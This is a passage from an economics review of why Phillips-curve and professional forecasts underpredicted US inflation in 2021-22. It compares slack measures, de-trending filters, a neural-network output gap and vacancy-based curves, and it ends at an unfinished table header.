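Atkeson and Ohanian's naive forecast is that inflation will stay where it was. At the start of 2021 it would have predicted 1.4 percent, which was less accurate than the staff's forecast. At the start of 2022 it would have predicted 4.6 percent and missed by less than half a point, while the staff missed by more than 2 points. A year later it would have been much too high, because core inflation slowed to a little over 3 percent in 2023. The naive forecast did well in 2022 because the shocks lasted longer than the staff expected, but it could not predict when inflation would start to rise or fall.

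### Professional forecasters

Other forecasters made similar errors. The next table lists predictions of core PCE inflation in 2021 by the quarter in which forecasters made them. The predictions come from Furman's *Why Did (Almost) Nobody See It Coming* (2022), slides for a February 2022 seminar.

| Forecaster | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of Professional Forecasters (median) | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
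| Fed policymakers | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| New York Fed model | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| **Actual** | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The New York Fed's model is of the same general type as the New Keynesian model that Del Negro and colleagues used to explain why inflation had not fallen much after 2008. Yet it had the lowest inflation forecast in early 2021, just before inflation rose. All the forecasts improved during the year, but mainly because forecasters could include the high inflation that had already occurred. Policymakers kept predicting that inflation would slow in the months ahead.

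Furman also found that many forecasters avoided forecasting the very low unemployment rates their own GDP forecasts implied. Standard estimates of how government spending affects output suggested that the relief laws of December 2020 and March 2021 could push unemployment down to 1.1 percent by the end of 2021, but almost no one forecast that. Between December 2019 and June 2021, the forecasting firm IHS Markit instead raised its productivity forecast for the end of 2021 by 5.4 percent. This allowed it to forecast higher GDP than it had before the pandemic, even though its employment forecast was 3.2 percent lower.

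In October 2021, forecasters still expected the inflation surge to end soon. The IMF predicted that inflation in advanced economies would fall to about 2 percent by mid-2022, and that recovering demand would have only a small effect on it. The Blue Chip survey of business economists forecast 3.2 percent inflation in 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Whom to blame for inflation*. The San Francisco Fed's *Is the American Rescue Plan Taking Us Back to the ’60s?* (2021) used the vacancy-unemployment ratio, which showed a much tighter labour market than the unemployment rate did. It still estimated that the Rescue Plan would add only about 0.3 percentage points a year to inflation through 2022.

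Did these forecasters trust their Phillips curves too much? Clements (2024), in *Survey respondents' inflation forecasts and the COVID period*, tried to find out from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Its members do not publish their models, so he inferred one for each person from that person's own forecasts. He used people who had answered at least 20 surveys between 1981 and 2019 and at least four in 2020–22. For each of them he estimated

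inflation forecast for a quarter = constant + b × (forecast for the quarter before) + f × (forecast for the quarter after) + γ × (unemployment forecast for that quarter)

The Phillips curve implies a negative γ. Clements fitted the equation to forecasts made before the pandemic, then checked how well it matched forecasts made during the pandemic.

After the pandemic began, the typical distance between a person's reported forecast and the equation rose to 1.6 times its pre-pandemic level for the current quarter and 1.35 times for three quarters ahead. In 2017–19 both ratios had been below 1. But people whose forecasts had followed the equation closely before 2020 tended to stay closer to it afterwards. Clements concluded that most forecasters had added judgement about the pandemic to their usual approach rather than abandoning it.

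This is rather indirect evidence about the Phillips curve, because the equation includes each person's inflation forecasts for the neighbouring quarters. It can fit well just because those forecasts change smoothly, even if the person ignores unemployment. When Clements left out the forecast for the following quarter, the relation between fit before and during the pandemic weakened and was statistically clear only for current-quarter forecasts.

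His accuracy results are easier to interpret. The median three-quarter-ahead forecast of CPI inflation stayed close to 2 percent throughout 2020–22. The reported forecasts for the current quarter had an RMSE about 25 percent lower than the naive forecast's, because forecasters knew about lockdowns and reopenings before the official figures included them. Their RMSE was about 10 percent higher than the naive forecast's one and two quarters ahead, and nearly equal to it three quarters ahead. The inferred Phillips curves also did worse than the naive forecast beyond the current quarter. Twelve quarters are a short test, but they suggest that forecasters' extra knowledge of the pandemic improved their forecasts for only about three months.

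### Did those who warned of inflation use a Phillips curve?

The best-known warning came from Lawrence Summers, a Harvard economist and former Treasury secretary. In *The Biden Stimulus Is Admirably Ambitious*, Summers (2021) supported relief for people whom the pandemic had hurt but questioned the size of the plan. He put the planned stimulus at about $150 billion a month, at least three times the shortfall in output (extract quoted in Noahpinion's *Larry Summers' misplaced stimulus anxiety*). Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, made a similar comparison and, according to The Fiscal Times, suggested a package of about $1 trillion instead.

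Econbrowser's *Biden Avoids Mistake of Insufficient Fiscal Stimulus*, a guest post on an economics blog, sets out the arithmetic. The plan was worth 9 percent of GDP, and output was about 3 percent below potential at the end of 2020. If each dollar of stimulus raises GDP by one dollar, then

output gap = 1.0 × 9 − 3 = +6 percent

If each dollar raises GDP by only 50 cents, the gap is still +1.5 percent. A VoxEU column put the gap implied by the warnings at around 14 percent.

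An output-gap Phillips-curve forecast begins this way, but the usual second step, multiplying the gap by an estimated slope, would have made the forecast much less alarming. Suppose again that 2 percent of output corresponds to one point of unemployment. Furman's slope of −0.17 on the unemployment gap then equals about 0.085 on the output gap, so a gap of 6 percent adds 0.5 points to inflation, and even a gap of 14 percent adds only 1.2. Raising inflation from 2 percent to 5 with a gap of 6 percent would require a slope of 0.5 on the output gap. That corresponds to −1.0 on the unemployment gap, which is steeper than Ball and Mazumder's estimate for 1973–84.

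The economist Paul Krugman relied on the Phillips curve's flat slope in his reply to Summers, writing that "even a very hot economy only leads to modest inflationary overheating", as quoted by VoxEU. He also cited stable expectations, which the missing disinflation seemed to have demonstrated. The VoxEU column observed that Summers and Blanchard had mentioned neither the Phillips curve nor anchored expectations, although they seemed to assume that the curve had a normal slope near full employment.

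Blanchard later described the critics' reasoning in more detail with Ben Bernanke in *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023). They wrote that the critics had feared that extremely low unemployment would make the Phillips curve steeper, and that people would notice higher inflation and begin to expect it. The critics were therefore using a kind of Phillips curve, but one whose slope and expectations could both change. Their warning came from a judgement that an equation fitted to recent data would fail when the stimulus was so large. As a share of GDP, the three pandemic relief laws together cost about four and a half times as much as the 2009 stimulus.

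In a follow-up reposted by the blogger himaginary (2021) in *Summers on Biden inflation*, Summers answered the objection that the Phillips curve was flat by saying that he had written of risks and had not confidently predicted inflation. His warning is therefore hard to score as a forecast, but it was more useful than the consensus. Summers (2022) pointed out a year later that respondents to the Survey of Professional Forecasters had seen essentially no chance that core inflation would exceed 4 percent in 2021.

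The critics were right about inflation, but Bernanke and Blanchard find them largely wrong about how it would start. Wages grew about as much as implied by the relationships the Fed had relied on, and longer-term expectations rose only modestly. Most of the early surge came from prices that rose faster than wages, especially for energy, food, cars and other goods in short supply. Labour-market tightness became more important later.

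That conclusion does not rule out the stimulus as a cause, because strong demand was one reason goods were scarce. Furman notes that the major US ports handled almost a fifth more imports in 2021 than in 2019. They were short of capacity because Americans were buying so much. Vehicles and parts contributed 1.1 percentage points to core PCE inflation in 2021, and everything else contributed 3.5 points.

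Furman suggested estimating inflation without the labour market. A forecaster would estimate how much the stimulus raises total spending in dollars, then how much the economy can produce, and treat the difference as higher prices. For 2021 this method adds between 1 and 4 percentage points to inflation. It explains better than a flat Phillips curve why a very large stimulus can raise prices while unemployment stays in its normal range. At the end of 2021, GDP was still 0.9 percent below IHS Markit's pre-pandemic forecast, so the large rise in output that the stimulus arithmetic implied had not occurred. But Furman proposed the method after the surge, and its range is wide. He thought it less useful for the following years, and his own forecast of core inflation in 2022, 3.5 to 4.5 percent, was also too low.

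### Wrong inputs or a wrong equation?

Peneva and colleagues separated errors in the Fed staff's inputs from errors in the model's specification. The staff repeatedly underestimated import and energy prices. They predicted the fall in unemployment well, partly because they had correctly predicted government spending, but they expected workers to return to the labour force sooner than they did. They were also too slow to raise their estimate of the natural rate of unemployment, so they projected that the labour market would become tight later than it did.

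To see how much these mistakes mattered, Peneva and colleagues fitted the equation to data for 1988–2019 and simulated inflation from the first quarter of 2020, using the actual unemployment rate, import prices and energy prices, and the staff's later estimate of the natural rate. The equation still predicted only a small part of the rise in inflation in 2021 and 2022, so most of the forecast error came from the equation's specification.

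The test favored the equation because the staff had raised their estimate of the natural rate partly with hindsight, which increased predicted inflation. In real time, they did not consider unemployment to be below the natural rate until about September 2021, so for most of that year the gap term lowered their inflation forecast.

Gopinath (2022), in *How Will the Pandemic and War Shape Future Monetary Policy?*, got almost the same result in a separate test. She used an equation for US core inflation with the unemployment gap, long-term expectations and oil prices, fitted to data for 1960–2019. It predicted that inflation would rise from 2 percent to about 3 percent by the second quarter of 2022, with unemployment contributing less than a quarter of a percentage point. Her sample, unlike the Fed staff's, included the 1970s, so the result does not depend on fitting the equation only to calm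 decades.

Outside the United States, forecasters made larger errors about demand. The IMF's *How We Missed the Recent Inflation Surge* (2023) found that countries producing almost 80 percent of world GDP had smaller output gaps than the IMF had projected in early 2021, because demand had recovered faster. Gopinath says the IMF's unemployment forecasts were also too pessimistic, but that with such flat Phillips curves, even perfect unemployment forecasts would have changed its core inflation forecasts little.

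Gopinath found that inflation exceeded the IMF's forecasts by more in countries where GDP had also done better than expected. If shortages alone had caused the errors, higher inflation should have come with lower output than expected. She takes the pattern as a sign that demand mattered more than the small coefficient on slack allowed. The specification error may therefore have included understating the effect of slack, as well as omitting supply shocks.

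After 2008, a conditional forecast from an accelerationist Phillips curve missed because the curve made inflation respond too much to slack over time. In the equation used for the 2021–22 conditional forecasts, inflation hardly responded to any of the variables, so those forecasts missed too.

### What the Fed staff changed

The staff kept the basic equation but supplemented it with new information and judgement. They began to follow shipping costs, ships waiting at ports, delivery times and retailers' margins to judge how long shortages would last. Before the pandemic, they had assumed that unusual price changes in particular sectors would soon fade and roughly cancel out. They now forecast prices for goods, housing and other services separately, and let large changes in any of them affect total inflation for longer. They also stopped assuming that prices raised by shortages would fall all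 the way back.

The staff made two other changes that gave past inflation and wages more weight. From the end of 2021, they raised their price forecasts when wages grew faster than their wage models could explain. In December 2021 they let trend inflation respond to high actual inflation, which raised projected inflation by as much as half a percentage point. This brought their approach slightly closer to an accelerationist curve, but they kept 2 percent as the long-run anchor, and their estimate of the trend never exceeded 2.3 percent. At the end of 2023 they returned to a constant trend, at 2.0 percent instead of the 1.7 percent they had used before the pandemic.

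The staff's forecast errors in 2023 and 2024 were smaller and roughly cancelled out. The new methods probably helped, but it is hard to tell how much because shortages were also easing by then, as the staff had been predicting since 2021. The decision not to return fully to an accelerationist curve has clearer support, because longer-term expectations stayed within the range of the previous two decades and inflation fell when the shocks faded.

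Peneva and colleagues still cannot say how much each part of the specification error contributed, because all the parts were strongest at about the same time, in a single episode. The equation left out supply constraints, and the unemployment gap may have understated how tight labour and product markets were. The Phillips curve may also have become steeper. "Speed effects" may have contributed too, in which prices rise because demand recovers faster than firms can expand, even if the level of output is not unusually high.

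The slope of the Phillips curve is especially hard to identify. Suppose a shortage of parts raises inflation by 3 percentage points just as unemployment falls from 5 percent to 4. On a chart of inflation against unemployment, the before and after observations seem to lie on a very steep curve, but the whole curve may have shifted up without getting steeper. To tell the difference, a researcher has to measure the shortage separately and know its effect on prices. The staff think that an upward shift of this kind caused most of the surge, and that a steeper slope and speed effects probably added to it. They consider any precise division between these causes "too bold".

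## Why did de-trended unemployment give the wrong sign in 2021?

US unemployment averaged 6.2 percent in the first quarter of 2021. Before the pandemic it had stayed below 4 percent for more than a year without causing much inflation, so 6.2 percent was slack relative to a pre-pandemic trend. Phillips curves that used such a trend produced lower inflation forecasts just as inflation began to surge. But if the trend includes the spring 2020 jump in unemployment, the same figures can indicate a tight labor market. Both results depend more on how the filter treats that jump than on how hard it was to hire workers in 2021.

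### How to extract a gap

Every de-trending method divides a series such as unemployment into a trend and a gap, uₜ = τₜ + gapₜ. The methods differ in what they assume about the trend. The most popular, the Hodrick-Prescott (HP) filter, chooses the trend that minimises

Σ (uₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ [(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²

The first sum grows when the trend is far from the data, and the second grows when the slope of the trend changes. λ sets the balance between them. If λ is zero, the trend equals the data, so there is never a gap. If it is very large, the trend is a straight line. Economists usually set λ to 1,600 for quarterly data by convention rather than estimating it.

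A band-pass filter keeps only cycles of a chosen length, often between one and a half and eight years, and assigns slower movements to the trend. James Hamilton, an econometrician, proposed another method in 2018 as a replacement for the HP filter. It predicts unemployment from its values two years earlier and treats the prediction error, vₜ, as the gap:

uₜ = b₀ + b₁uₜ₋₈ + b₂uₜ₋₉ + b₃uₜ₋₁₀ + b₄uₜ₋₁₁ + vₜ

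In its simplest version, the gap is just the change in unemployment over two years.

State-space models specify how each part moves. In a typical one, the natural rate takes a random step each quarter and the gap, xₜ, fades gradually:

u*ₜ = u*ₜ₋₁ + εₜ

xₜ = a₁xₜ₋₁ + a₂xₜ₋₂ + eₜ

An algorithm called the Kalman filter then finds the most likely values of both. Many researchers add a Phillips curve as a third equation so that they can also use inflation data to estimate the natural rate.

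Official bodies often estimate potential output with a production function, using normal levels of labour, capital and productivity. The European Commission and the International Monetary Fund both do this, according to *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (Barigozzi, Lissona and Luciani, 2025). Someone still has to decide what is normal, usually by smoothing, so these estimates share many of the filters' weaknesses.

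### Why the latest estimate is the least reliable

In the middle of a long series, the HP filter gives each quarter's own figure a weight of about 6 percent in that quarter's trend, and the rest comes from the quarters before and after. At the end of the series there are no later quarters, so the weight on the latest figure rises to 20 percent. The filter also extends the trend's recent slope. It therefore counts part of a new recession or boom as a change in trend until later data correct the error. Statistical agencies hardly revise the unemployment rate, so almost all revisions to an unemployment gap come from this end-of-sample problem. Output gaps also change when the agencies revise GDP.

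A forecaster can extend the series with forecasts before filtering it, as Ashley and Verbrugge did, but this helps only if the forecasts are good. Hamilton's method uses no later data to estimate the gap at each date, so its estimates change little as new data arrive, although they may still be a poor measure of slack.

In *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, Orphanides and van Norden measured how much the problem harms inflation forecasts. They applied twelve measures of the output gap to each quarterly edition of US output data published from 1965 to 1999, then compared the results with final estimates made from the data available in early 2000. The revisions were often as large as the gaps, and for many methods the real-time and final gaps frequently had opposite signs.

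For example, an economist who used the HP filter in early 1969 would have found output below trend for the previous two years and expected inflation to ease. The final estimates put output above trend in the second of those years. In early 1996 the filter made the opposite error, showing an overheated economy when the final data showed slack.

Their forecasting equation related inflation over the next four quarters to recent inflation and recent output gaps:

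π⁴ₜ₊₄ = α + Σ βᵢπₜ₋ᵢ + Σ γᵢyₜ₋ᵢ + eₜ₊₄

Here π⁴ is average inflation over four quarters and y is the output gap. Many versions of the equation fitted past inflation well when they used final gaps. When Orphanides and van Norden used only the information available at the time, the forecasts were often less accurate than ones that ignored the gap. Revisions harm such a forecast in two ways, because the forecaster multiplies a wrong gap by a coefficient estimated from other wrong gaps. Orphanides and van Norden suggested that the Phillips curve itself might also be incomplete or too unstable to use.

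The Fed made a similar mistake with unemployment in the 1970s. Economists in the 1960s commonly put the natural rate at 4 percent. According to a Federal Reserve (2025) speech, the Fed was slow to raise its estimate as the baby boomers, who were unemployed more often because they were young, entered the workforce. An estimate that is too low makes ordinary unemployment look like slack, as also happened in early 2021.

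### Unemployment in 2020 and 2021

At the start of 2021, the labour market had plenty of slack by several standards. Quarterly unemployment had risen from 3.6 percent at the end of 2019 to 13.0 percent in the second quarter of 2020, then fallen to 6.8 percent by the end of that year. *Question #3 for 2021*, published on the economics blog Calculated Risk on January 1, 2021, argued that the official rate still made the labour market look much healthier than it was. Fed policymakers were projecting a rate between 4.7 and 5.4 percent for the end of 2021. The Cleveland Fed's *Recessions and the Trend in the US Unemployment Rate* (2021) projected that unemployment would eventually return to 3.6 percent if the country avoided recessions for long enough.

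The table shows the gap between the official quarterly unemployment rate in 2021 and each of four trends. A positive gap means slack. The real-time HP row uses only data up to each quarter, and the last row also uses data from several later years.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate (percent) | 6.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Gap from a fixed trend of 4 percent | +2.2 | +1.9 | +1.1 | +0.2 |
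| Change over two years (simple Hamilton gap) | +2.3 | +2.3 | +1.5 | +0.6 |
| HP gap, real time | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.3 | −1.8 |
| HP gap, with later data | +1.3 | +1.0 | +0.3 | −0.5 |

Unemployment was above the fixed trend all year, which indicates slack. With a slope of −0.2 and inflation expectations anchored at 2 percent, the first-quarter gap of 2.2 percentage points gives an inflation forecast of 2 − 0.2 × 2.2, or about 1.6 percent. Core PCE inflation in 2021 was 4.6 percent.

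The real-time HP filter shows a tight labour market throughout 2021 because the 2020 spike in unemployment raised its estimate of the trend. When unemployment reached 13.0 percent, the estimated trend rose from 3.3 to 5.1 percent in a single quarter. The estimate also began to slope upward, reaching 6.5 percent by mid-2021, long after unemployment had started to fall. Unemployment dropped below the estimated trend in early 2021. The calculation uses no data on wages, job vacancies or prices, so it would have shown the same tightness even if inflation had collapsed.

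With later data, the filter's estimate of the 2021 trend falls to just under 5 percent, which implies slack in the first three quarters. The estimate for 2019 also changes. In real time, the filter put the trend at 3.2 percent at the end of that year, which implied slight slack even though unemployment was close to a fifty-year low. With the pandemic included, the filter spreads part of the 2020 jump in unemployment backwards and puts the 2019 trend at about 4.9 percent, which implies that the economy was badly overheated in that same quarter.

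Hamilton's method only delays the distortion. In the second quarter of 2022, it compares unemployment of 3.6 percent with the 13.0 percent of two years earlier. The simple version of the method gives a gap of −9.4 points, down from zero the quarter before. With a slope of −0.2, that gap would add 1.9 points to the inflation forecast.

One solution is to remove the shock before estimating the trend. Barigozzi and colleagues did this for the euro area, using 118 economic series. They estimated their model on pre-pandemic data, measured the pandemic's effect on each series, removed it, and re-estimated the model on the full period. They assigned the pandemic effect to neither potential output nor the gap, because it is still unclear how far lockdowns reduced what the economy could produce. Their estimate of the gap predicted inflation better than common alternatives, and it accounted for at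 least 30 percent of the rise in core inflation after the pandemic. But they had data up to late 2024, while a forecaster in early 2021 did not know when the pandemic's effects would end or which of them would last.

The wrong sign also added little to the forecast error. Replacing the fixed trend with the real-time HP trend raises the first-quarter forecast from about 1.6 to 2.0 percent, still far below actual inflation. As Furman calculated, no plausible gap produces a high forecast when the slope is so flat. A new measure of slack could explain much of the surge only if it also had a larger effect on inflation.

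### A gap learned from inflation

Goulet Coulombe (2022), in *A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap*, claims to have found such a measure. Ordinary filters calculate the gap without using inflation data, and the forecaster hopes it will predict inflation. Goulet Coulombe used a neural network, a flexible statistical model trained on examples, to build the combination of activity data that best predicts inflation.

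A standard network mixes all its inputs together, which makes it hard to tell why it predicts high or low inflation. Goulet Coulombe separated them into groups, which he called hemispheres, and let them meet only in the last step:

predicted inflation = long-run trend + θₜ × short-run expectations + γₜ × gap + ζₜ × commodity prices

The long-run trend depends only on the date. The network estimates short-run expectations from surveys and past prices, and it estimates the gap from data on the labour market, industrial production and national accounts. The coefficients θ, γ and ζ can vary only with the date. This restriction is needed because only the product γₜ × gap, the gap's contribution to inflation, can be estimated from the data. A large gap with a small coefficient would fit as well as a small gap with a large coefficient.

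The model uses 248 quarterly US series and has over two million parameters, far more than there are quarters of data. To limit overfitting, Goulet Coulombe trained each network on 85 percent of the quarters, stopped training when its errors on the other 15 percent were smallest, and averaged many networks.

Conventional gaps showed deep slack for years after 2008. The network's gap closed by about 2011 and then showed slight slack until around 2018, which gave the model little basis for predicting lasting deflation. The network produced the same pattern when trained only on data through 2007, so the pattern did not come from fitting the missing disinflation.

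When he trained the network on data up to the end of 2019 and then gave it the pandemic data, its gap showed a very tight economy from late 2020. To find out why, he shuffled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much the gap changed. Weekly hours in manufacturing and an index of job vacancies mattered most, while unemployment and GDP hardly mattered. Vacancies were rising sharply in 2021, although unemployment was still above its pre-pandemic level. The choice of data doesn't fully explain the result, because a simple linear combination of the same series gave a gap that stayed close to zero or showed slack throughout 2021.

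His forecasting test runs from 2008 to the third quarter of 2021. Each forecast uses revised data, but only for earlier quarters, and he retrained the networks once a year. He forecast CPI and core CPI inflation in the next quarter, and average CPI inflation over the next year. He compared the networks with several benchmarks, including an autoregression, one-year and ten-year averages of past inflation, several Phillips curves, and a state-space model by Joshua Chan, Gary Koop and Simon Potter that de-trends unemployment.

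Excluding 2020, the networks' errors were 10 to 25 percent smaller than the autoregression's. The ten-year average was among the closest to the networks in accuracy because inflation was stable for most of the period, but it could never have predicted a surge. In the year-ahead forecasts covering late 2020 to the third quarter of 2021, the networks predicted average inflation of about 4 percent. A Phillips curve with survey expectations and oil prices predicted 2.5 percent, and the Chan-Koop-Potter model predicted less than 2 percent. That model's forecasts were too low for most of 2008–12 and all of 2021.

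The networks failed badly in 2020, when they treated the lockdowns as an ordinary slump and predicted a steep fall in prices. Goulet Coulombe left those forecasts out of his main comparison, along with the year-ahead forecasts for the first half of 2021. This was partly justified because an extended version of the model, also trained only on pre-pandemic data, estimated the reliability of its forecasts and correctly rated those for the second half of 2020 as almost worthless. But much of the model's measured improvement came from the recovery from the same shock, so the average overstates how well it performed.

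He also chose the design in 2021, when inflation was already high, so later forecasts are a better test, though there are few. In September 2022 he published predictions for the third quarter in *Forecasting and Understanding US Inflation with Artificial Intelligence*. The version with the equation above predicted annualised CPI inflation of 5.5 percent, a percentage point above the median professional forecast. The outcome was a little over 5 percent. A less restricted version predicted a much higher rate.

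The network's explanation for the surge is less reliable than its forecasts. In the 2022 draft, the network attributes the rise in inflation first to a sudden jump in short-run expectations and then to the gap. In the journal version (Goulet Coulombe 2025), it attributes the rise to a large positive output gap from late 2020. The estimated gap also depends on which inflation rate the network is trained to predict. For the second quarter of 2021, the gap showed slack when the network was trained on total CPI inflation, but tightness when it was trained on core inflation or on inflation over a full year.

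*Who Saw It Coming?* offers a rival explanation that does not require a new measure of the gap. It attributes the 2021 forecast failure mainly to the data used to estimate the equations, which came mostly from the calm decades after the mid-1980s. Giving more weight to the 1970s, or adjusting the constant term in line with earlier experience, removed much of the error. If a conventional equation can be fixed this way, the inflation surge is weaker evidence for a hidden gap that only a neural network can find. But a forecaster in early 2021 would have needed a reason to think the 1970s were the right comparison.

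### A higher natural rate

Crump, Eusepi and colleagues (2022), in *The Unemployment-Inflation Trade-off Revisited*, kept unemployment as the measure of activity and concluded that the natural rate had jumped. In the revised version of March 2024, they divide unemployment into three parts:

uₜ = ūₜ + (uₜ − u*ₜ) + (u*ₜ − ūₜ)

The first part, ū, is a slow trend calculated from the rates at which men and women in three age groups enter and leave unemployment. It has fallen since the early 1980s, to a little over 4 percent, as women's careers became less interrupted and workers and firms grew older. The second part is the unemployment gap, and the third is the difference between the natural rate and the trend.

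They inferred the natural rate from price inflation, expected inflation and five measures of wage growth. In their Phillips curve, current and expected future gaps determine underlying inflation, which here excludes the direct effects of supply shocks:

underlying inflation ≈ long-run expected inflation − κ × (xₜ + βEₜxₜ₊₁ + β²Eₜxₜ₊₂ + …)

Here x is the unemployment gap, β is a discount factor of 0.99, and the slope κ is only 0.03. So what people expect matters far more than the current gap, as in Del Negro and colleagues' model.

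Using coefficients estimated on data up to 2019, they found that the natural rate rose from 4.9 percent at the end of that year to a peak of about 7 percent, and was still 6.6 percent at the end of 2023. (The paper gives two dates for the peak, 2021 and the end of 2022.) The unemployment gap reached −3.5 points in the first half of 2022, the tightest labour market in data going back to 1960. Underlying inflation rose from 2 to 4 percent, but they attribute most of the surge in actual inflation to temporary supply shocks.

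The result depends almost entirely on the wage data. When Crump and colleagues left out wage data from late 2019 onwards, the estimated natural rate stayed close to its slow trend, the gap in mid-2022 was near zero, and supply shocks accounted for the whole surge in inflation. Wages may have risen for reasons other than a lasting change in the labour market, such as workers seeking compensation for higher prices. In that case, the model's estimate of the natural rate could be too high. Gordon's adjustable natural rate had the same weakness in the 1990s.

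However, there is independent evidence that hiring was unusually hard. Firms filled vacancies at a record low rate in early 2022, and job seekers wanted higher pay than before the pandemic. Advertised pay also rose quickly, even for the same job at the same firm. These facts suggest that the labour market was tight, but they don't establish that the natural rate was as high as 7 percent.

The fall in inflation in 2023 is harder to explain, because unemployment stayed below 4 percent, almost 3 points under Crump and colleagues' estimate of the natural rate. In their model, inflation fell partly because people expected unemployment to rise and the natural rate to fall, closing the gap. Professional forecasters did expect unemployment to rise, and Crump and colleagues had not used those forecasts in their estimates. But unemployment had not risen by the end of 2023, so this part of the explanation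 depends on a mistaken expectation.

Their distinction between the slow trend and the natural rate helps explain why de-trending failed. The San Francisco Fed (2022) similarly distinguishes the unemployment rate expected in the longer run from the rate at which inflation is stable now. The two were about equal in late 2019, but by May 2022 the stable-inflation rate was well above the longer-run rate. A smooth trend estimates the longer-run rate, but a Phillips curve requires the stable-inflation rate, so de-trending could have given the wrong sign in 2021 even if the trend had been estimated perfectly.

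### Which measures showed slack, and when?

The next table compares published measures for 2021. Only the Fed staff's row shows what forecasters believed at the time; the others come from calculations published in 2022. Goulet Coulombe estimated the last two models on data up to 2019, so the surge did not affect their fit.

| Measure | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed staff, real time | Slack | Slack | Tight from about September | Tight |
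| Congressional Budget Office output gap | Slack | Slack | Slack | Slack |
| Chan-Koop-Potter filter | Slack | Slack | Slack | Near zero |
| Neural network, total CPI | Tight | Slack | Tight | Tight |

The Chan-Koop-Potter filter's estimates did not clearly agree with the neural network's until the first quarter of 2022, about a year late. The Fed staff changed their view sooner. Peneva and colleagues report that by September 2021 the staff considered unemployment, then 4.7 percent, to be below the natural rate. If so, they must have put that rate above 4.7 percent and had already moved away from a pre-pandemic trend, although too late to help their forecasts for that year.

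Fed policymakers did not necessarily agree. In a September 27 speech quoted in Employ America's *In Defense of the 2020 Fed Framework's Emphasis on Full Employment*, Williams, by then president of the New York Fed, said that demand for workers was very high but that "we still have a long way to go" to reach maximum employment. The two positions can be consistent because millions of people had left the labour force, and a policymaker who expected them to return could see room for more jobs even if firms were struggling to hire from among those looking for work.

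A large enough supply shock can raise prices in a slack economy, so high inflation alone does not prove that the slack readings were wrong. Showing that the economy was tight requires other evidence, such as vacancies, hiring difficulties and pay. That evidence is strong for the end of 2021 and early 2022 but much weaker for the first quarter of 2021. Unemployment was still above 6 percent in that quarter, and the measures that showed a tight economy were an HP filter distorted by the 2020 jump in unemployment and a neural network whose gap changed sign a quarter later.

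## Did new measures of slack or a curved Phillips curve repair the forecasts?

After 2021, economists tried to repair the Phillips curve in two main ways. They measured slack with job vacancies as well as unemployment, and they let the curve steepen as the labour market tightened. Both changes raise predicted inflation for 2021 and 2022, but in most tests by much less than the original forecast error. Inflation fell by more than 4 percentage points between 2022 and 2024 while unemployment barely rose. Most of the revised equations had implied that such a fall would require a recession.

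### Vacancies in place of unemployment

Cecchetti, Feroli and colleagues (2023), in *Managing Disinflations*, point out that the unemployment gap was no more negative in 2022 than in 2019, when core PCE inflation was below 2 percent. But by the second quarter of 2022, US employers had two vacant jobs for every unemployed worker, a ratio last seen in 1945. A higher vacancy-unemployment ratio (V/U) plausibly raises inflation because firms take longer to fill jobs and workers find them sooner, so workers can hold out for better pay. Régis Barnichon and Adam Shapiro compared nine measures of slack and found that V/U forecast price and wage inflation best. Vacancies had also mattered more than unemployment in Goulet Coulombe's neural network.

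Laurence Ball, Daniel Leigh and Prachi Mishra built the best-known forecasting equation of this kind and presented it at a Brookings Institution conference in September 2022:

median CPI inflation = expected inflation + f(V/U) + g(headline shock)

Expected inflation is the ten-year forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The headline shock is total CPI inflation minus median CPI inflation, and represents energy prices and supply problems. The equation uses 12-month averages of the shock and of vacancies per unemployed worker (V/U). f and g each contain their variable, its square and its cube, so the effect of one more vacancy per unemployed worker can differ between a slack and a tight labour market.

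Peneva and colleagues tested a simpler repair, changing the Fed staff's linear equation only by replacing the unemployment gap with V/U. The change raised predicted inflation by only 0.15 percentage points in 2021 and 0.45 points in 2022, a small fraction of the errors in the staff's March 2021 forecasts. V/U and the unemployment gap had moved closely together before the pandemic, so the earlier data could not show whether vacancies had a separate effect. The equation's coefficient on slack also still came from decades when inflation hardly responded to slack.

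V/U would have given little warning anyway. It rose above 1 only in the third quarter of 2021, after the surge had begun. The latest figure available for the staff's October forecast was from August, and it was only slightly above its pre-pandemic level. A forecaster who watched vacancies instead of unemployment could have forecast 2022 better, but would not have predicted the start of the surge.

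Over longer periods, the same V/U can go with very different inflation rates. Cecchetti and colleagues note that it reached 1.52 in 1969, when core PCE inflation was 4.7 percent. In 1980 it was only 0.73, and inflation was 9.2 percent. They therefore subtract a slowly changing normal level. To find it, they estimate the usual relation between vacancies and unemployment,

ln v = a + b ln u

and use it to calculate the vacancy rate that goes with the natural rate of unemployment. The difference between actual V/U and this normal ratio is the V/U gap. It corrects for some of the changes in how many vacancies firms post at a given unemployment rate, but it also brings back the natural rate, which V/U had seemed to make unnecessary.

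### A curve with a kink

Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson argued that the Phillips curve becomes steeper when the ratio of vacancies to unemployed workers (V/U) exceeds 1. In their theory, workers resist wage cuts when jobs are scarce, so slack lowers inflation only a little. When V/U is above 1, firms compete for workers and wages rise freely. Using US data for 2008–2022, they found that inflation was about 2 percent when V/U was 1 and responded more strongly to V/U above that point. A curve of this shape could explain both episodes, because the economy was on the flat part after 2008 and on the steep part in 2022.

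Cecchetti and colleagues estimated a similar "hot/cold" curve with a kink where the V/U gap is zero:

effect of slack = h × gap when the gap is positive (a hot labour market)

effect of slack = c × gap when the gap is negative (a cold one)

In data for 1962–2019, h was 0.68 and c was close to zero. A V/U gap of 1 therefore adds 0.68 points to annualised inflation in the next quarter. The coefficients on past inflation sum to 0.85, so if the gap lasts, its effect builds up to 0.68 / (1 − 0.85), or about 4.5 points. In data for 1985–2019, h was 0.31 and the coefficients on past inflation summed to 0.61, so the effect of a lasting gap builds up to 0.8 points. This estimate of h is also so imprecise that the true value could easily be zero.

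They then gave each equation the actual values of slack, import prices and an index of supplier deliveries for 2020–22. The table shows the RMSE of predicted core PCE inflation, in percentage points.

| Slack measure | Shape of curve | Fitted to 1962–2019 | Fitted to 1985–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
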